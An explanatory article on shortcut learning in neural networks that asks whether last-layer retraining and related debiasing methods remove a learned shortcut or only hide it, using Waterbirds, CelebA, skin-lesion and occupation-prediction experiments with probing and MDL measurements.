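# Does a fix at the output layer remove a learned shortcut or only hide it?

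## What is a learned shortcut, and what could removing it mean?

A shortcut is a rule that a model learns because it predicts the right answer in the training data, but that fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many examples. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but missed them on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could make a decent guess from that because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

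Retraining a large network from scratch is expensive, so many repairs keep most of what it has learned and change what happens near the output. Last-layer retraining fits a new final layer to the network. Concept erasure changes the network's internal description of an input so that a chosen concept no longer shows in it. Safety fine-tuning trains a language model (a network that writes text) a little further so that it refuses harmful requests. Any of these can make a model behave better on its developers' tests. The shortcut may then be gone, or it may still be in the network but unused. People use the word "removed" for both cases.

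### Representations, last layers and average loss

Most layers of a classifier network turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called the representation. In ResNet-50, an image network common in this research, the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer, or output layer, then computes a score for each class by multiplying each entry by a weight, summing the products and adding a constant. The score of class k is w_k · h + b_k, where h is the representation, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The output layer contains only the weights w_k and the constants b_k.

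Training sets the weights. The standard recipe, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for weights θ that make the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here the x_i are the n training inputs, the y_i are their labels, and the loss ℓ grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The loss doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer, so a rule that is right for 95% of the examples lowers the average a great deal, whichever features of the input it uses. Fine-tuning runs the same kind of procedure on a network that has already been trained, usually with a smaller dataset.

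Ordinary testing does not expose the problem either. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. Shape, size and position all separate these classes, so testing on new images of the same kind cannot show which of them the network uses. When the researchers moved the objects to other positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had relied on position.

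### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset, Waterbirds, that makes this kind of failure easy to measure. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of ocean and lakes or of forest. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training set 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The bird is the core feature, the property that actually settles the answer, and the background is the shortcut cue. Each combination of label and cue makes up a group. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the number of training images in each:

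| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1057 |

A rule that looks only at the background gets 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, which is 95%, and gets every image in the two small groups wrong. For this reason researchers report worst-group accuracy: they compute accuracy in each group separately and quote the lowest figure. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM, it reached 97.3% on average on the test images and 60.0% in the worst group. The average is so high partly because they weighted the groups by their share of the training set, where the two small groups together make up 5%. On the training images the network made no errors in any group, so its training record gave no warning. (Waterbirds also contains some wrong labels, as Hill and colleagues note, so a few of the apparent errors may be the dataset's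 own.)

Which feature is the shortcut depends on the question. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned the task around and trained networks to name the background. Now the bird was the misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the ordinary test images and 93.1% on images of the backgrounds with no bird in them. (Their paper prints the four training counts with land and water exchanged. The table above agrees with Sagawa and colleagues, who count 56 waterbirds on land.)

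### A model small enough to check by hand

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared a network's scores for whole Waterbirds images with its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The bird and background scores added up to close to the score for the whole image, so a sum of two terms is a reasonable simplification of what the last layer does.

Let c stand for the bird and s for the background, each +1 for the water kind and −1 for the land kind. The correct label is c, and the representation is the pair (c, s). The last layer computes a score from this pair and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. The table gives the score under three choices of weights.

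| Bird c | Background s | Weights (1, 2) | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1, wrong | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1, wrong | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |

Suppose a trained model's score is 1c + 2s, where c is the evidence from the bird and s is the evidence from the background. The model errs whenever the two disagree, because it gives the background twice as much weight. If they agree in 95% of images, its accuracy is 95% and its worst-group accuracy is zero. Real networks are less extreme, because the evidence from the bird is stronger in some images and sometimes outweighs the background.

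Changing the weights from (1, 2) to (1, 0) eliminates the errors. Last-layer retraining aims for this kind of change, and on Waterbirds it raises worst-group accuracy considerably. But the representation is still (c, s), so the weights (0, 1) would recover the background perfectly, and restoring the weights (1, 2) would bring back every error.

The weights (2, 1) also give no errors, yet switching the background from water to land still lowers the score by 2. Reliance is this change in the output when the cue changes, and worst-group accuracy measures it only indirectly. If the evidence from the bird falls below half its strength, as with a bird half hidden by reeds, the errors come back.

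### What a probe can show

The reader with weights (0, 1) is a simple probe. Belinkov (2021) describes the general procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers take a trained model f, record its representation f_l(x) at some layer l for many inputs x, and train a second classifier g to predict a property z from those recordings, without changing f. If g does well on new inputs, the representation contains information about z. This does not show that f uses that information, because f only supplies the recordings.

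In practice, a model can contain information that it does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only past-tense training sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these encoders still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe on an encoder trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text reached 82.9%. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started from. In a further comparison with the same type of encoder, starting from random vectors instead lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

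So a successful probe does not show that a model relies on the information the probe finds. A probe's raw accuracy also needs a baseline. Belinkov reviews studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, and others in which the probe had memorised its own training examples. As a control, Hewitt and Liang train the same probe on randomised labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and more flexible ones badly. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since a different probe might have found it. Probes remain widely used, subject to these cautions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting networks, describes them as a standard tool for finding safety-relevant concepts in language models, including refusal and implanted backdoors.

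O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, point out that retraining only the final layer will not make the cue any harder for a probe to decode. No experiment is needed to show this, because the earlier layers are frozen and produce exactly the same vectors before and after retraining.

### Four meanings of "removed"

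Someone who reports that a repair has removed a shortcut may mean any of the following:

1. The output no longer relies on the cue.
2. No probe of a stated kind can read the cue from the representation.
3. The old behaviour does not return under further training of a stated kind and length.
4. No special context brings the old behaviour back.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the rest. Small examples show that none of the first three guarantees either of the other two.

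In the toy model with weights (1, 0), the output ignores the cue, but a probe still recovers s. The errors can also return. If someone trains the last layer on images that pair birds and backgrounds at random, with labels that follow the background, the weight on s grows, the weight on c shrinks, and the model soon classifies birds by their backgrounds again.

Even if no probe can read a cue from a network's representation, the network may still use the cue or be able to relearn it. Suppose the representation is a single number, r = cs, where c is the kind of bird and s is the background (+1 for water, −1 for land), and the network uses r as its score. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and backgrounds are assigned at random, r is equally likely to be +1 or −1 over either background, so no probe can guess s from r better than chance. But changing the background still flips the answer,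 and the model is wrong about every bird on land. Now suppose the representation contains only c. The background is still visible in the photograph, so fine-tuning the earlier layers on images where background predicts label can rebuild the missing feature.

Resistance to further training is weak evidence that a shortcut is gone. Suppose the weights start at (2, 1) and the last layer is trained on images in which bird and background always agree. In those images c and s are equal, so every step of ordinary gradient descent (the usual method, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss) adds the same amount to both weights. Once the total added to each is t, the weights are (2 + t, 1 + t). On a conflicting image, where s = −c, the score is (2 + t)c − (1 + t)c = c, which is correct however long the training lasts. Yet the probe still reads s perfectly, and the output relies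 increasingly on s. The same model would fail quickly after training on labels that follow the background. A claim that a behaviour "does not come back" therefore means little without details of the training data and the amount of training.

A model may also use a shortcut only in certain contexts. Suppose the weight on s is 0 for ordinary photographs and 2 for photographs with a watermark. On any test set without watermarks, the model makes no errors and shows no reliance on the background. A tester would find the fault only by thinking of watermarks or coming across one in a search, and no list of contexts to test is complete.

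### Information in the input and information in the weights

Which of the four a repair should achieve depends on where the information is. The background of a Waterbirds image is in the input, and encoding it helps a network describe the photograph. The reversed task of Kirichenko and colleagues requires this information, and so would using the same network later to sort pictures by habitat. Removing the background so thoroughly that no probe could find it would make the network's description of the image worse. For the bird classifier, the sensible goal is an output that does not rely on the background, and that stays that way through whatever further training the model receives and in whatever contexts it is used.

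A memorised fact is different because the input need not contain it. Suppose a language model can complete a private person's telephone number from the name alone. The name does not contain the number, so the digits must come from the weights. Complete removal is a meaningful goal here, and it means leaving the model as if it had never trained on the number. Researchers make this comparison precise in work on unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model's weights. If the number comes back after a little training on unrelated text, it was in the weights all along. If it comes back after training on the number itself, we can't conclude anything until we check how fast a model that never knew the number would learn it. The test prompt must also leave out the number, since any good representation of a prompt that contains the number will contain it too.

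Many behaviours of language models depend on both the input and knowledge stored in the weights. When a user asks for help with a poison, the request is in the input and the chemistry needed to answer it is in the weights. A model has to recognise such requests to refuse them, so a probe that detects "this request is harmful" does not count against the fix. Chemistry knowledge left in the weights might count against the fix if the developers had promised to remove it.

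The phrase "output layer" also means different things in these cases. Last-layer retraining literally changes the output layer, replacing one linear map and nothing else. Safety fine-tuning can change every weight in a language model, and it counts as a repair at the output only by analogy, because much of its effect seems to fall on how an answer begins. A method that can change every weight can still act mainly through the last layer. An example from the work on Waterbirds is group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed. It trains the whole network to lower the loss of its worst group instead of the average loss. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) attributed the method's gains largely to a better weighting of features in the last layer, and little to a better representation of the core features. Researchers can't divide safety fine-tuning so neatly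 into representation and last layer in advance, so they need experiments to find out how deep the change goes.

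## How does retraining the last layer reduce reliance on a shortcut?

Last-layer retraining leaves the representation unchanged, so it can work only if the representation already contains the core feature in a form that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko and colleagues found in 2022 that representations often do. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), is the usual baseline in later work.

### The procedure

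1. Train the whole network by ERM on the full training set, shortcut included. This stage needs no labels for the cue.
2. Freeze the network and throw away its last layer. Run a held-out set of examples through the rest and store their representations. Someone must have labelled these examples for both class and cue.
3. Balance the groups: keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
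4. Rescale each entry of the representation to mean zero and variance one, then fit a new last layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes, labels y_i = ±1 and representations h_i, the fit in step 4 finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

(1/m) Σ log(1 + exp(−y_i (w · h_i + b))) + λ Σ_j |w_j|

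where m is the number of examples in the draw. The first term is the ordinary logistic loss. The L1 penalty adds λ for each unit of weight, so a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it lowers the loss at a faster rate than λ. Kirichenko and colleagues chose λ by fitting on half of the held-out data and comparing worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on all of it.

The penalty matters because there is so little data. On Waterbirds, the new layer has 2,048 weights and roughly 500 images to fit them. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy there from 87.7% to 92.9%. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, averaging three fits raised it from 85% to 88.6%. Retraining more of the network on the same images did not help. On Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers did as well as retraining only the last one, and retraining all layers from scratch gave 35.6%.

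Retraining the last layer also works better on examples the network has not seen before. When Kirichenko and colleagues reused training images for this step, the score on CelebA was 80.7% instead of 88.3%. They think this happens because the network has already fitted the few minority-group images in its training set and so represents them differently from new minority-group images. A last layer fitted to the training images then works poorly on new ones. They tested this by leaving the minority groups out of the first stage and using them only to fit the last layer. This did better than using them in both stages on three of four datasets, and the score on CelebA rose to 89.0%.

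### Gains and costs

Kirichenko and colleagues also used three datasets that, unlike Waterbirds, were not made by pasting pictures together. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the cue is gender, because blond men make up only 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, the model must determine whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the cue is words such as "no" and "never", which are common in the contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to determine whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is any mention of a group such as women, Muslims or black people.

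| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Mean, ERM | Mean, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Group DRO, which needs a cue label for every training example, scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% in the worst groups of the same datasets. Retraining the last layer with a small labelled set comes close to these scores on every dataset except perhaps MultiNLI. Retraining can work even when the first-stage network does badly in its worst group. With a stronger penalty on large weights during ERM, the Waterbirds network scored only 24.1% in its worst group, and retraining its last layer raised that to 88.0%.

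The loss in mean accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. These means again weight each group by its share of the training set, so on Waterbirds 73% of the weight rests on landbirds over land, where the background gives the right answer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and reported accuracy for each group. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 95.6% on landbirds over land and from 96.5% to 95.1% on waterbirds over water. It rose from 72.9% to 92.6% on waterbirds over land and from 86.5% to 91.3% on landbirds over water. On their test images, where half of each kind of bird has the unusual background, average accuracy rose from 91.2% to 93.5%. Giving up a shortcut lowers accuracy where the shortcut works, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the shortcut will fail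 in use.

### Was the core feature there all along?

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4% in its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% without any change to its last layer. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%. The biased network could evidently tell the birds apart, and its failures came from the weight it gave to the background.

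On Waterbirds, much of the core feature was in place before the biased training began, and that training did not destroy it. The networks described above all started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave a new last layer to an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7% accuracy in the worst group. When they started from random weights instead, training on Waterbirds and then retraining the last layer gave only 53.9%. CelebA is better evidence that a network learns core features from biased data. There, retraining the last layer of a network that had started from random weights raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%, while ImageNet features alone gave 73.1%.

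In the Dominoes experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on images that each stack two small pictures. The top picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the shortcut. The bottom picture determines the label and, depending on the version of the dataset, shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The top digit matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the learned representation, using data with balanced groups, to measure how accurately the bottom picture could be classified from it.

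When the top digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer classified all three versions almost as accurately as a network trained without any shortcut. When the match was 100%, the original networks scored zero in the worst group because they relied on the top digit alone. A new last layer could still distinguish the 7s from the 9s with 99% accuracy, and it also did well on coats and dresses.

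Not all of this shows that the networks had learned the core feature, because features that separate a 0 from a 1 may also separate other shapes. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top digit only and then fitted a last layer for the bottom picture. Accuracy was 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the coats and dresses, and 61.4% for the cars and trucks. At 100% correlation, only the 7s and 9s clearly beat their control. Accuracy on coats and dresses was about the same as in the control, so we can't infer much from it about what the network learned from the clothes. Cars and trucks also stayed near their control, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Retraining the last layer fails here because the network has hardly any useful features for it to put weight on. Once an easy digit predicts every training label, minimizing the loss hardly requires the network to learn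 what distinguishes a car from a truck. One conflicting example in every hundred was enough for the network to learn more of that difference.

Between these extremes, the repair gradually becomes less effective. In another test from the same paper, networks sorted handwritten digits into five classes, with colour as the shortcut. Colour matched the label in 99.5% of the training images for one network and in all of them for another, and both networks scored zero in the worst group. Retraining the last layer raised their scores to 80.4% and 77.3%, respectively. A network trained without the correlation reached 94.5%.

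### Why balancing the groups works

A short calculation shows what the balanced set contributes. Take the two-number model of a bird and its background, with score a·c + b·s, and let q be the share of images in which bird and background agree. The average logistic loss is

q log(1 + e^−(a+b)) + (1 − q) log(1 + e^−(a−b))

With the bird's weight a fixed at 1 and q at 0.95, as in the Waterbirds training set, the loss is lowest at b ≈ 2.17, so the background counts for more than twice as much as the bird. If q is 0.5, the loss is the same for b and −b, and because it is convex, its minimum is at b = 0. Relying on the background then does at least as much harm on conflicting images as it does good on the rest.

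Balanced held-out data does not fully explain why retraining the last layer helps. LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that it helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, a result they called a "free lunch". In December 2025 Hill and colleagues, a group that includes LaBonte, investigated why. They first hypothesized that the cause was neural collapse, a tendency of long-trained networks to map all training examples of a class to nearly the same representation. The majority group would dominate that shared representation and bias the original last layer. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, and gradient descent on them would move the last layer towards the max-margin classifier, the one that keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary. Theory links that classifier to good worst-group accuracy under some conditions.

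The experiments supported neither half of the idea. Hill and colleagues measured collapse as the ratio of the spread of representations within classes to the spread between class means, which goes to zero as classes collapse. The ratio had not gone to zero on any of the four datasets after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. The retrained layer was also still far from the max-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations below 0.3 for every group on Waterbirds and around zero on CivilComments.

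The balance of the held-out set did predict whether retraining worked. The researchers varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately in the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the total amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, they gave the ordinary networks the held-out data as extra training data. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. Retraining the last layer at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at that ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments but weaker on CelebA and MultiNLI. On MultiNLI, perfectly equal groups were not even the best choice, so balance explains most of the effect but not every result.

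On the standard versions of the datasets, retraining on an equally unbalanced held-out set made results worse or changed them by no more than the variation between runs. LaBonte and colleagues had used class-balanced retraining, in which the held-out set has equal numbers from each class, regardless of group. Hill and colleagues trace the earlier "free lunch" to two details. On CelebA and CivilComments, the starting networks had been trained with a poor method of balancing classes, which left a lot of lost performance for the new layer to recover. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where the groups are more evenly balanced than in the training set.

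Automatic feature reweighting, another variant, tries to get balance without cue labels for the examples it trains on. It gives held-out example i a weight proportional to

β_{y_i} exp(−γ p̂_i)

where p̂_i is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, β evens out the classes and γ ≥ 0 sets the strength. Take γ = 4. An image to whose correct class the network gave a probability of 0.10 then counts about thirty times as much as one with 0.95. The images that a biased network gets wrong come mostly from the minority groups, so the weights do roughly what a balanced draw would do. In the Waterbirds training set, for comparison, landbirds over land outnumber landbirds over water by 19 to 1. At γ = 0 the method becomes class-balanced retraining. Mislabelled images also get large weights, which is a weakness of any scheme that goes by the network's errors.

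Hill and colleagues leave two questions open. There is no good theory of why ordinary training learns core features alongside shortcuts, and nobody has worked out in detail how retraining on a better-balanced dataset shifts the weights between them in a real network.

### Why a linear layer leans on high-variance features

Balance is a property of the data the last layer trains on, but the shape of the representation also matters, according to Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Suppose the background moves its entry in the representation up or down by 5, and the bird moves its own entry by 1. To change the score by one unit, the layer needs a weight of 0.2 on the background but a weight of 1 on the bird. Most ways of fitting a last layer keep the sum of squared weights small, so they favor the background,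 which adds only 0.04 to that sum while the bird adds 1.

The general argument runs as follows. On data that a linear layer can separate, logistic regression with a vanishing penalty tends to the max-margin classifier, which minimises ‖w‖² subject to y_i w · x_i ≥ 1 for every example. Rotate the axes so that they follow the directions in which the representations vary, with variances λ_1, λ_2 and so on, and let v_k be the weight on direction k after rescaling it to unit variance. Then

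‖w‖² = Σ v_k² / λ_k

Using a direction of small variance adds much more to the sum of squared weights than using one of large variance. If the shortcut is a strong, simple signal and the core feature is faint, the classifier will lean towards the shortcut. The slow convergence that Hill and colleagues observed does not remove this bias, because any fit with an ordinary penalty on squared weights includes the same sum.

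Whitening rotates and rescales the representation so that every direction has variance one and no two directions correlate. The penalty becomes Σ v_k², which no longer favors directions with large variance. Scaling each entry separately, as DFR does, is weaker because it leaves the correlations between entries in place. If a hundred entries all encode the background and move together, each can have variance one while their common direction has variance one hundred.

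Holstege and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with one core feature, one spurious feature and a varying number of noise features. The spurious feature was scaled up five times and agreed with the label in 90% of cases. With many noise features, an ordinary classifier used the spurious feature to classify those 90% and memorised the other 10% using the noise features. They also proved formulas for the classifier's weights after whitening, as the data grow and noise features outnumber examples. With their settings, the formulas give a weight of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the spurious one. Even with its larger scale, the spurious feature contributes only 0.02 to the score.

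On real data, the gain from whitening depends on the dataset. Holstege and colleagues fitted a last layer to the training representations without any cue labels. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over scaling each entry separately. It also helped significantly on CelebA. On MultiNLI the difference was not significant, although the classifier did move to lower-variance directions. Holstege and colleagues suspect that negation words are not a simple feature in this sense and may carry real information about the answer. Adding whitening to DFR and automatic reweighting improved both further on Waterbirds but gave no significant gain on the other datasets.

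The method assumes that the shortcut varies more than the core feature. If the core feature varies more, whitening would take away an advantage that the core feature should keep. Whitening also doesn't remove any information from the representation. It rotates and rescales the features, which can be undone exactly, so the background remains as readable as before.

### What retraining leaves behind

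Everything so far depends on having enough examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared DFR and other corrections where data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong, as in many medical settings. They note that people often cannot label the groups by hand, and the automatic tool they tested had trouble with complex features and severe imbalance. They also note that when a validation set has only a handful of minority examples, worst-group accuracy on it is too noisy for choosing settings. In their tests, methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than DFR and group DRO.

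Some reliance on the shortcut remains even when the last layer is retrained with plenty of data. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, then changed the backgrounds of test images. The prediction stayed the same in 92.4% of cases, up from 87.5% with a last layer trained on the original images. The share of images in which the network named the class of the background instead of the object fell by about a quarter, from 14.8% to 11.2%.

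Retraining the last layer was less effective at reducing reliance on texture. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. A standard ImageNet network had a shape bias of 21.4%. Retraining the last layer on stylised images, in which an algorithm has replaced the original textures, raised it to 34.0%, while a network trained from scratch on such images reached 81.4%. Some of the texture bias therefore lies in the last layer, but most of the difference between these networks seems to lie in earlier layers. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with training from scratch.

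Le and colleagues applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in their data have a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones do. To test the missing combination, the researchers pasted patches into images of malignant lesions.

| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
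| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper reports that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but both figures are for the group that was worst before retraining, malignant lesions without a patch. By the usual definition, worst-group accuracy after retraining is 77.7%, because benign lesions without a patch are now the worst group. Retraining therefore raised accuracy on one group without patches and lowered it on the other. Much of this shift could come from the change in class balance alone. About 88% of the training images are benign, but the balanced set used for retraining is half malignant, so the new layer will call more lesions malignant regardless of how it treats patches.

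Before retraining, accuracy on malignant lesions was almost the same with or without a patch, but afterwards it differed by nearly 13 points. The balanced set had only 60 malignant lesions with a patch, and in all of them the patch had been pasted in. The new layer may have learned to recognise the pasting, which would be a new shortcut, but we can't tell from the accuracies.

Le and colleagues also looked at which parts of the representation the new layer used. On average, it gave zero weight to 96% of the entries, or neurons, for skin lesions and to 65% for Waterbirds. Some of the discarded neurons responded to patches or image borders, while some of those with large weights responded to the lesion alone. But other retained neurons responded to both lesions and patches. They were active at the centre of the lesion when the picture had no patch, and their activity moved to the patch when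 it had one.

A linear last layer can sometimes separate signals that a neuron mixes. If one neuron computes c + s and another computes s, the layer can subtract the second from the first to recover c. A neuron that responds to the patch instead of the lesion when a patch is present is harder to correct, because in patched images it carries little information about the lesion, and reweighting it cannot restore that information. Retraining cannot change what the neuron computes while the earlier layers are frozen, so the last layer has to get the missing information from other neurons, if they carry it.

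This evidence comes from activation maps, which colour an image to show where one neuron, or the weighted sum of all neurons, is active. Le and colleagues show a few examples but do not count how many neurons are mixed. They also warn that the maps may be inaccurate and that results from one skin dataset cannot be assumed to hold for others. Comparing the model's score for the same lesion with and without a patch would measure the remaining reliance more directly, provided that pasting in the patch left no other traces in the image.

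## Does the shortcut return when the output layer is trained again?

Retraining the output layer can correct a model's reliance on a shortcut or bring it back, depending on the training data. Deep Feature Reweighting corrects it by training the new layer on balanced groups. If the representation still contains the cue, a layer trained on data where the cue predicts the label will tend to rely on the cue again.

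Researchers test this by taking a model that already behaves better, freezing everything below the output layer, and training a new output layer to see how much of the old behaviour returns. In an early version of this test, *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) trained linear and non-linear classifiers on frozen sentence representations after debiasing to see whether they could relearn the bias.

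### Predicting occupations from biographies

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022), Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov ran the test on RoBERTa, a language model with 120 million parameters that turns text into vectors. The model had to predict people's occupations from almost 400,000 online biographies, without the opening sentence, which states the occupation. Gender can serve as a shortcut because it correlates with occupation. For example, only 15% of the software engineers in the training set are women.

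The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, with a linear classification layer on top, on four versions of the training set:

- the original biographies;
- a subsampled set, which drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men;
- an oversampled set, which repeats biographies of the rarer gender to the same end;
- a scrubbed set, which leaves out first names and words such as "she", "husband" and "Mr".

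They tested every model on biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. For each occupation, they computed a gap, the share of women the model classified correctly minus the share of men. They correlated these gaps with the percentage of women in each occupation. A high correlation means the model recognises women best in occupations where women are common, as we would expect if it uses gender as a hint.

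Next they froze each fine-tuned RoBERTa, discarded its classification layer and trained a new one. They trained every new layer on the original training set, which includes the gender imbalance and gendered words. The figures are averages over ten random fine-tuning seeds, with ten new layers for each fine-tuned model.

| Fine-tuning data | Correlation before | Correlation after | Sum of gaps before | Sum of gaps after |
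|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Oversampled | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |
| Subsampled | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Subsampling initially cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and left accuracy at 86.1%, but training a new output layer brought the correlation back to 0.70. Compared with the refitted model that had no debiasing, about five sixths of the improvement in the correlation disappeared, as did about three fifths of the improvement in the sum of the gaps.

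Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing superficial, and a further experiment supports them. They trained only a classification layer on top of the standard pretrained RoBERTa, which had never been fine-tuned on biographies. The correlation was 0.84 with the original data and 0.16 with subsampled data, although the representation was identical. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. Training the last layer on balanced data can evidently reduce reliance on the shortcut by itself, as it does on Waterbirds.

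In the same experiment, a layer trained on the original data produced a correlation of 0.84 on a network that had never learned to predict occupations. The return to 0.70 therefore does not prove that the subsampled model kept a hidden link between gender and occupation. The model kept gender in a readable form, and the original training set supplied the link again.

### Measuring how cheaply a probe can extract gender

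Orgad and colleagues measured how easily a probe could detect gender using minimum-description-length (MDL) probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020. MDL probing accounts for the effort a probe needs to learn a concept as well as its final accuracy. Accuracy alone can hide a large difference between a concept that a classifier learns from a few hundred examples and one that takes many thousands.

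Imagine a sender who must transmit the gender label of every biography to a receiver who already has the representations. With K equally likely labels, each costs log₂ K bits if the representations are no help, so n labels cost n log₂ K bits. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a small first block at this full price. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, where a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The total is

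L_online = n₁ log₂ K − Σ_i Σ_j log₂ p_i(y_j | h_j)

where n₁ is the size of the first block, p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and j runs over the examples in block i + 1. Orgad and colleagues made the first block 2% of the data and let the training set grow in ten steps. Compression is the full price divided by this total:

C = n log₂ K / L_online

A compression of 1 means the representations save nothing. A higher figure means the probe learned the concept quickly, predicted it confidently, or both.

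| Model | Compression | Bits for 10,000 gender labels |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with random weights | 5.61 | 1,800 |
| Pretrained, no fine-tuning | 10.12 | 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned, original data | 4.12 | 2,400 |
| Fine-tuned, oversampled | 8.52 | 1,200 |
| Fine-tuned, subsampled | 3.57 | 2,800 |
| Fine-tuned, scrubbed | 1.70 | 5,900 |

The network with random weights scores higher on compression than most of the trained ones, presumably because words like "she" can be detected in the vectors whatever the weights are. Compression is therefore useful for comparing models, but one model's score means little on its own.

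Subsampling improved the model's behaviour the most but hardly changed its representation. The difference in compression, 3.57 versus 4.12, is not statistically significant. Oversampling doubled the compression, and after the output layer was retrained, the oversampled model was more biased than the model without debiasing. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating examples of the rarer gender may encourage the network to learn correlations with gender.

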